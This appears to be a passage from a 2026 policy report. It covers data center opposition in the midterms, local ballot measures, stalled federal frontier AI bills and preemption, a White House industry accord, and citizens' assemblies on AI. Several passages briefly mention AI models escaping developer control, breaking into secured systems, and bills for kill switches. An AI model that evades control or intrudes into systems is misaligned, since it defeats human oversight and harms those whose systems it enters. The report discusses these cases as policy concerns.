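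The same calculation for the cost of living shows why that is wrong. About 90 percent of voters called it crucial or major, and about 60 percent of those backed Democrats. If nearly all the others backed Republicans, the cost of living contributed about 18 points (0.9 × 20), which is more than the whole margin. The calculation counts each voter once for every issue she cares about, and it includes people who would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

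The issue affects the result only if it changes how people vote or whether they vote. The exit poll doesn't measure switching, but suppose that 5 percent of the voters who called the issue crucial switched from Republican to Democratic because of it. They would make up 1.15 percent of the electorate (0.23 × 0.05). Each switcher takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 2.3 points. That could decide a close race but not a national election that Democrats won by 10 points. A person who would otherwise have stayed home moves the margin half as much as a switcher, and anyone who switched toward the Republicans reduces the effect.

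CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue evidently wasn't enough to make those voters switch sides.

### Opposition to data centers and the Democratic vote

In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centers and how they planned to vote. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Among opponents, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to the party's losses.

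The adjustment rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Democrats dislike data centers and also vote for Democrats. Anger at the president could still be the explanation, because it can vary a lot among people of the same party. Trump was one of very few national politicians who praised data centers, so people who turned against him in 2026 had a reason to turn against data centers too.

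A made-up example shows how large the resulting error could be. In it, 100 independents are alike in ideology, age and income, and data centers have no effect on anyone's vote.

- Fifty are angry with Trump. Of these, 80 percent oppose data centers, and 80 percent vote Democratic.
- Fifty are not. Of these, 50 percent oppose data centers, and 40 percent vote Democratic.

This gives 65 opponents of data centers, 40 angry and 25 not. Of these, 42 (65 percent) vote Democratic, compared with 18 of the other 35 people (51 percent). A researcher who didn't ask about Trump would find a gap of more than 13 points and might attribute it to data centers, even though data centers changed no votes.

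This kind of error is especially likely in a wave election, when many voters turn against one party for several reasons at once. The researchers also can't rule out that some people chose the Democrat first and then adopted her position on data centers. They measured voting intentions in August, before most of the campaign. Interviewing the same people several times during the year could have shown whether those who turned against data centers later changed their vote.

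### Texas and Ohio

Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

The sharpest reversal came in the Texas governor's race. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, the state legislator Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction, and won the election.

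Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better if he had turned against data centers earlier, but thought Abbott had lost by too much for this to have saved him. In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by 12 points. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that pre-election polls had understated the Democrat's margin by 8.9 points in both races. The identical errors suggest a statewide swing rather than a problem specific to Abbott. But Paxton had also reversed his position on data centers, so the issue may have hurt both men.

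In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Environmental campaigners say Husted lost his seat because he voted for tax breaks for data center developers. They have an interest in saying so, but the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns had also warned earlier in the year that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

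Brown led by about 5 points with nearly all the votes counted. If 23 percent of Ohio's voters also called the issue crucial, about 11 percent of them would have had to switch from Husted to account for Brown's whole lead (5 ÷ 0.46, since each switch changes the margin by two votes). That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one issue, and Brown was already well known in the state as a former senator.

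The advertising data don't clearly support either side. Candidates and groups spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, and Democrats accounted for $234 million of it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Reason cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centers, so that the ads no longer set the candidates apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have run more of these ads in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

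### Who campaigned on frontier AI?

The arguments in Texas and Ohio were about permits, tax breaks and power bills. A voter would not learn from Hinojosa's moratorium or Brown's attacks on Husted what Hinojosa or Brown thinks a developer should do when a model fails a safety test.

A few candidates had a record on frontier models. Bores lost his Manhattan primary, but his opponent Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won, but his victory is also hard to interpret because he had a long record on housing and other issues. Rutinel's victory is weaker evidence of voters' views on frontier models, because his Colorado law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems.

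Polling on which party voters trust has the same gap. After the election, Hart Research polled voters in battleground districts for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. The voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, though neither party had been ahead in August. They also thought, by 56 to 20 percent, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. The wording of the second question encourages agreement, and Climate Power released the results itself. A party that is losing badly may also lose trust on most issues.

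Even if the Democrats' 21-point lead on data centers is reliable, it wouldn't show that voters trust them to decide whether OpenAI may release a model. But voters do seem to want Democrats to act. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Forty of 41

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40, according to both Mills and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Of those 40, Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. Crowell & Moring's figure of more than 40 restrictive measures passed is therefore too high. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected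 a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, including data centers.

Other counts differ a little. Engadget, writing while officials were still counting votes, used Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which listed 45 measures. Reason counts two wins for the industry. Some of the difference comes from what each count includes. The Redbud tracker covers zoning votes, agreements with developers and advisory questions as well as bans.

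Some accounts also make the results sound much broader than they were. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), presents town votes as state votes. The researchers in Talking Points Memo refer to an "outright ban" in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, but all 41 measures were local, and voters adopted no statewide ban or pause in either state. Ohio campaigners are still collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would prohibit large data centers, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

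A ban on data centers in Sunbury won 79 percent of the vote, and restrictions in Perry won 87 percent. WVXU reported these figures on 10 November, before each county's board of elections had confirmed them, but the margins are too large for routine corrections to reverse. Across the votes held nationwide, 77 percent of voters sided against data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In the exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The match may be partly luck, since most of the places that held votes were ones where people had already organized. But it suggests that people mean what they tell pollsters about data centers, and will vote that way when a ballot separates the issue from the choice between parties. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and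 Republican areas in these votes.

Many of the measures are narrower than a full ban. The most common kind in the Midwest limits a data center's electricity demand, usually to 25 megawatts. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Most projects that already have permits will go ahead, because state law often protects existing approvals.

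### A stand-in for AI?

Some analysts think people voted against data centers because they were afraid of AI and had no other way to vote against it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Data centers are also easier to see than AI models, which are invisible to most of the people they might harm.

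There is evidence that opposition to data centers reflected concerns about AI itself, not just local issues such as water use. In the exit poll, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centers, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether they would lead to more surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

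But people mostly gave other reasons when researchers let them answer in their own words. In the August survey, 28 percent mentioned environmental damage, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. That figure could be too low, because people may give practical reasons that sound more respectable than a vague fear. Even so, the ballot measures mostly set limits that fit the practical complaints, such as caps in megawatts or gallons. Climate Power also calls data centers a proxy, but for anger about rising utility bills.

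The exit poll also limits how much the stand-in theory can explain. About 60 percent of voters thought AI would hurt society more than help it, and 76 percent opposed a local data center. Even if everyone in the first group opposed a data center, another 16 percent of voters opposed one without sharing that view of AI. That is about a fifth of all opponents, and the true share is probably higher.

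Fear of AI is also broader than concern about AI safety. The young union members Mamo met in Michigan were afraid for their careers, and a rule requiring developers to report break-ins by their models within 72 hours wouldn't address that fear. So a vote against a data center is evidence of support for safety rules only if the voter was thinking about AI misuse or loss of control, rather than her job or something unrelated to AI. Some voters surely were, but we can't tell from the election results how many.

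The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which people object mainly to the effects on bills, water and land, and distrust of AI makes them less willing to accept those effects. The next few years may show whether that is right. At least 14 Democratic governors have acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and pay their own costs. If opposition falls where companies do this, the dispute was mainly about local effects. If people still oppose data centers that lower their bills and use little water, distrust of AI probably explains more of the vote than their answers to researchers in August suggested.

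## What turns public concern into law?

Public concern is most likely to become law when legislators fear losing their seats over an issue, or when an event increases support for an existing bill. Most American voters wanted caution on AI in 2023, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on how developers test or release frontier models.

Laws often differ from what the majority wants. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. The match was closer on issues that got more public attention.

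### Where a bill can stop

Congressional leaders send each bill to the committees that cover its subject, so a broad AI bill can go to several. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the schedule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split up their 269-page draft of June 2026 because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers, now called the FRONTIER Act, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had not yet held a hearing on them.

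In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes, and overwhelming public support doesn't guarantee them. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes and failed.

Senators can pass a bill without a vote by unanimous consent, but then a single objection stops it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this in September 2026 with a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely before January.

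Trump can veto any bill that passes both chambers. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump might still sign a safety bill, and told NPR's McQue (2026) that "he changes his mind every day", in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

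The opposition party may prefer a veto to a new law. Groseclose and McCarty argue in *The Politics of Blame* (2001) that legislators sometimes send a president a popular bill because they expect him to veto it and look extreme. They found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after vetoes. Democrats who want to run on AI in 2028 could gain more from a vetoed bill than from a modest law that Trump signs, even though only the law would make anyone safer.

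Even a law that a state has already passed isn't safe, because Congress can preempt it.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. State officials of both parties objected, a five-year compromise collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push to override state AI laws, voted to remove the provision once he knew he had lost.

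Republican leaders failed again that autumn when they tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts by June. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia objected separately.

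In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to propose a federal law, and the White House published its framework for one in March 2026. According to AP, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship, and teach Americans to use AI. None of these requests deals with a model that escapes its developer's control.

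Obernolte and Trahan's draft followed on 4 June. It would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. They could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the audits and the limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

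Few Democrats accepted the trade. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The labor federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also criticized it, while two technology trade associations supported it.

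By the time the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill covers. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Rep. Trahan's office, this won over Public Knowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that wants stricter AI rules, still objected to the preemption. ARI added in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

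In July, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Her November outline would instead let states go further than the federal rules. By then her party had won the House, so from January she will no longer need the Republican votes she needed in July to pass a bill there.

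Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Letting states keep stronger laws makes the bill easier to pass in the House, but it removes the part that Republicans and many companies wanted most, and Trahan will still need Republicans in the Senate.

### Which bill?

By December, part of the problem in Congress was that there were too many bills. Obernolte and Trahan's bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, but no bill yet had enough support to pass. The proposals differ most in who could stop a dangerous model. The table draws on Crowell & Moring, Broadband Breakfast, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

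| Proposal | Main requirement | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports | The commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Keeping the ability to shut systems down | The Department of Homeland Security, after certain incidents |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Access for the National Security Agency before release | The agency, because release generally depends on following its recommendations |
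| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A pause in advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Congress, through the ban itself |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, public safety plans and outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Under the American AI Security Act, the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so models could go out without the mandatory review if the agency had too few staff.

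The superintelligence ban, by contrast, could be too broad. Its definition includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorization, which several models demonstrated in 2026. If that ability counted heavily, the ban could cover models already on sale. The word "superintelligence" has also become confusing, because in September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

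Modest measures draw more agreement. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Their agreement removes some of the opposition, but it doesn't produce 60 Senate votes.

The Senate can act quickly when more is at stake for its members, as it did on data centers. Six days after the midterms, senators voted 73–25 to advance a bill, introduced only in September, that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs that data centers create. The bill also had support from people who want faster permits for energy projects, so the vote wasn't purely a response to angry voters. By then, no frontier safety bill had come to a vote in either chamber.

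### A narrow law, and limits on the executive

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees Trump's veto as useful. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that because Democrats can't pass heavy regulation over a veto, they have a chance to pass a light law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

This is probably right about what could pass, but it is less clear that Congress would return to pass the rest. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step", but public attention often fades after a first step. A narrow law is more worth accepting if it creates an agency that can see test results, since that agency could give a later Congress evidence for stronger rules, and less so if it displaces state laws that already do more.

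People who want stricter rules and people who distrust government can also agree that the executive branch should not improvise, as it did in June with its order against Anthropic's Fable 5. A statute can give officials more power than they have now and still limit how they use it. After the Fable 5 order, LawAI, a law and AI research institute, argued that the country needed a transparent and democratically legitimate way to handle dangers from AI. It called the June draft the best attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

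Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, focuses on limiting the government's power to block AI models. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

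If the draft had been law in June, officials would have had to explain themselves to a judge before taking Fable 5 off sale, which would have made them more accountable. But the developer usually knows far more about its model than the department does, and a judge who waits for convincing evidence of a catastrophe may wait too long. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Officials shut down Anthropic in June, so the company has an obvious interest in making that harder to do again.

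### Committees, caucuses and subpoenas

Democrats had 56 Senate seats and a House majority of at least 259 to 173 for the new Congress. Their first dispute was over which committee should handle AI.

In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader to consider a select committee on AI. Hickenlooper (2026) called the next two years an "audition" before voters on affordability, accountability and AI safety. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, supported a joint committee of both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen also promised mandatory independent evaluations of leading developers. But on 1 December senators chose Chuck Schumer, who hadn't taken a position on the committee.

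Lawmakers who would lose authority to a new committee were less enthusiastic. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details, and Sanders, who is expected to chair another committee, didn't endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to keep their authority.

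A special committee helps only if it can write bills. In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on climate change, chaired by Ed Markey, but gave it no power to send legislation to the floor. It held dozens of hearings, but the main climate bill still had to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee. The House passed the bill in 2009, and it then died in the Senate for lack of 60 votes. A committee on AI with the same limits would draw attention to the subject without removing any of the obstacles to passing a law.

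Hearings are useful if the public can watch them. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed meetings on AI, at which technology executives spoke to senators. The bipartisan group he led then recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI, including safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy for the later failure of several AI bills that had support from both parties. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The climate committee's experience suggests that open hearings alone might not have changed the outcome, but they would have let voters find out who opposed what.

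In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead it. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to find out why and advise Congress on a response. A caucus is a voluntary group and can't compel anyone to testify, so it will depend on what developers and officials choose to tell it.

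The new majorities' committees can compel testimony without a Republican vote or Trump's signature. Democrats have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Pat Ryan says that in the summer OpenAI refused to answer questions about other break-ins. A committee could demand those answers in January.

Investigations have limits too. If a company defies a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to Trump. If Congress sues instead, the case could take months or years. Frontier safety also has to compete with data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses.

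The Nvidia scandal shows how an event can help a bill advance. Lawmakers had already written several proposals to restrict chip exports to China. After the scandal, they pushed to attach them to the defense bill, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and presidents find it hard to veto. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days. Sponsors of a frontier safety bill could use the same route if they have a text ready when the next incident happens.

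### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election, looks partly like a response to public pressure. Two weeks earlier, Trump had said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that companies could regulate themselves. In the accord, the signatories promised internal controls and outside audits. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for caution that month, so the election may not have been the main reason for the accord.

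The accord gave the public reassurance but no new information. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to building "trust with customers and the public". But under its four layers of control, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the layers requires publication of their findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so even published results would be hard to compare.

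Voluntary promises can still change what companies do. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) found that toxic emissions from American industry fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They concluded that companies had cleaned up partly to avoid regulation. By the same reasoning, the accord will work best while Congress seems likely to act, and Trump's veto makes that less likely.

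A closer precedent is from 2023, when President Biden persuaded leading AI companies to promise outside testing, better security and more openness about their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done. The average was a little over half of the possible points overall, but only 17 percent for protecting model weights from theft. The low security score shows that outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had kept that promise. It doesn't prove that they broke it, because they may do more about security than they disclose.

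The accord's strongest sentence may be its statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Six executives and the president have agreed in writing that the measures are feasible. A legislator who proposes making the same audits mandatory and their results public can cite that agreement.

### Why states may act sooner

Most state legislatures can pass a bill by simple majority, and in many states one party controls both chambers and the governorship. Democrats took full control of six more states in November and will hold 30 governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which could make those states more willing to bring cases against technology companies.

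Party control doesn't guarantee strict laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones close to companies' existing practices had become law. California fits this pattern. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill by Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

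State laws can also make a federal law more likely, because companies dislike following several sets of rules. In the 1960s, carmakers fought pollution standards until California had its own and other states began to consider them, and then supported a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission standards for new cars but let California keep stricter ones. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that new state laws are putting similar pressure on Congress.

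If Congress adopts Trahan's floor, states can keep adding requirements. A ceiling would prevent this, and without pressure from the states, companies would have little reason to support further federal rules. Developers that say they want regulation may therefore disagree with safety advocates more about preemption than about the rules themselves.

### Britain has fewer obstacles and still no frontier law

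A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces almost none of these obstacles. It controls most of the Commons' timetable, bills pass by simple majority, the House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year, and no monarch has refused to approve one since 1708.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the party won 411 of the 650 seats. More than two years later, on 7 September 2026, the government published an update on its AI work that listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill and a single regulator. The government normally has to reply to a committee's report, but it doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

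The British case suggests that removing the filibuster and the veto from American politics wouldn't be enough. Governments also need a reason to act, and British ministers had reasons to wait. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the promised bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain also wants investment from the American companies it would regulate. A minister who offended those companies would face the consequences immediately, while few voters would notice that the promise had been broken.

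### Persuading legislators when no seat depends on it

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tried to persuade British legislators by emailing them, asking for meetings, and explaining the risk of human extinction in plain terms. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that in little more than a year the group briefed over 150 lawmakers, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. He concludes that most politicians had never heard the argument, and that other groups were wrong to think it too strange to make.

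The numbers are ControlAI's own, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email. Even so, lawmakers were willing to publicly put their names to the concern, which is evidence against the view that politicians won't discuss extinction.

It is much weaker evidence of how they would vote. Even if all 112 were members of the House of Commons, they would be about 17 percent of it. Supporting a statement also carries almost no political risk for a legislator when there is no bill, no organized opposition in her constituency and no instruction from her party. None of the 112 had to choose between supporting AI safety and having a job in the government.

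Two American experiments suggest that legislators respond more reliably to the people who elect them. Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents supporting a school anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Neither bill threatened a powerful industry, so the effect could be smaller for AI. But both experiments measured legislators' votes, which ControlAI's count does not.

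Persuading legislators can be useful even without electoral pressure. A persuaded legislator can question ministers on the record, which makes their later claims of ignorance harder to believe. She can help write a bill before an accident, when there is time to get the details right. She may also rise to a more influential position, as Lieu did in November when House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post, four months after he introduced the kill switch bill. A campaign with limited time might therefore do better to persuade one minister or committee chair than 20 members who have no control over the agenda.

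ControlAI could test how firm its support is by asking the 112 legislators to take a political risk, such as voting for a frontier AI amendment against their party's instructions. If most refused, the group would know that it had informed them but that only their voters could persuade them to do more.

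## Can citizens' assemblies do what elections cannot?

Unlike elections, citizens' assemblies can produce a considered public answer to a single question about AI, but they can't make anyone act on it. In most exercises on AI so far, the government or company that asked for advice promised only to take it into account.

### How an assembly works

Organizers usually follow six steps. The Belgian figures come from *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU. The Swiss figures come from *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

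1. Lottery. Organizers invite people at random. In Belgium they wrote to 16,200 people, and 1,170 volunteered.
2. Balancing. A second draw picks members from the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Belgium's panel had 60 members and Switzerland's had 40. The Belgians each got €320, and parents got child care.
3. Evidence. Experts who disagree with each other make their case and answer members' questions.
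4. Discussion. Members talk in small groups, with a facilitator who stops a few confident people from doing all the talking.
5. Recommendations. Members draft proposals and vote on them. The Swiss members cut eight groups of issues to five, then approved 20 proposals.
6. Reply. The sponsor says publicly which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. In Belgium's small German-speaking region, which has a permanent citizens' council, the regional parliament has to do this.

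Sponsors of citizens' assemblies often neglect the last step, which is responding to the recommendations. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) notes a recurring complaint that institutions respond vaguely or not at all.

The lottery is also less random because most people decline. About 7 percent of the Belgians who got a letter volunteered, and in Switzerland only 177 of 7,000 did. Among the Swiss volunteers, 49 percent had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of everyone who answered the organizers' survey. The second draw lowered the share to 37.5 percent, but it couldn't correct for traits that nobody had recorded, such as having free weekends.

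An assembly is too small to serve as an opinion poll. If a country is evenly split on a question, even a perfectly random group of 60 people will divide 36 to 24, or more unevenly, about 15 percent of the time.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed a different exercise, the deliberative poll, to measure what the public would think if it had time to learn about an issue. Researchers survey a large random sample, have the participants discuss the issue and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Participants don't have to agree or write joint recommendations. Researchers can also survey a control group that held no discussions, to see how much opinion would have changed anyway.

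### What a lottery can and can't fix

Supporters want assemblies to make up for three weaknesses of elections. An individual voter has little reason to study AI, but a member of a 60-person panel has one vote in 60 and several days to prepare. Elections also combine many issues in one vote, while an assembly considers one subject. And because members never face re-election, they have no votes to lose by taking a distant disaster seriously.

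Nobody can punish the members of a citizens' assembly for a foolish recommendation. A minister who ignores them also risks little unless voters take up the cause, because the members have no power to punish anyone. They can't force a developer to show them its test results either, so they have to rely on what witnesses choose to tell them.

Few people outside an assembly notice it. The Belgian members wrote that they were surprised by how little interest the country's media took in them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, relate this to a trade-off that Fishkin identified between equality, wide participation and careful discussion. Elections provide equality and wide participation, while deliberative polls provide equality and careful discussion but are hard to extend to large numbers of people.

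The philosopher Cristina Lafont draws the harsher conclusion that if an assembly decides, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they did not choose. Petit and Oleart (2026) endorse it in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. A member may change her mind for good reasons after three weekends of evidence, but her neighbors haven't heard that evidence and may find the result baffling.

### Five exercises on AI

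The table draws on several further sources. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) and Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describe Meta's forum, and MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* reports the change of opinion there. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise Anthropic ran with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* covers the European panel.

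| Exercise | Participants | Question | Change of opinion | What the sponsor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What rules should a chatbot follow? | Not measured | Trained a research model on the rules and used one of them in a product |
| Meta and Stanford, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide how chatbots deal with users? | More receptive to AI | Said the results would complement expert advice |
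| Belgian government, February–April 2024 | 60 Belgians | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should European leaders focus on? | Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry fell from 3.5 to 2.8 | Promised to pass the report to politicians |
| EPFL, November 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | Which issues does AI raise, and what should society and politicians do? | More favorable to AI | Published the proposals, with no official bound to reply |
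| European Commission, autumn 2026 | About 150 EU citizens | How can the EU strengthen democracy, including in its handling of AI? | Not reported | Said the 23 recommendations would inform its work |

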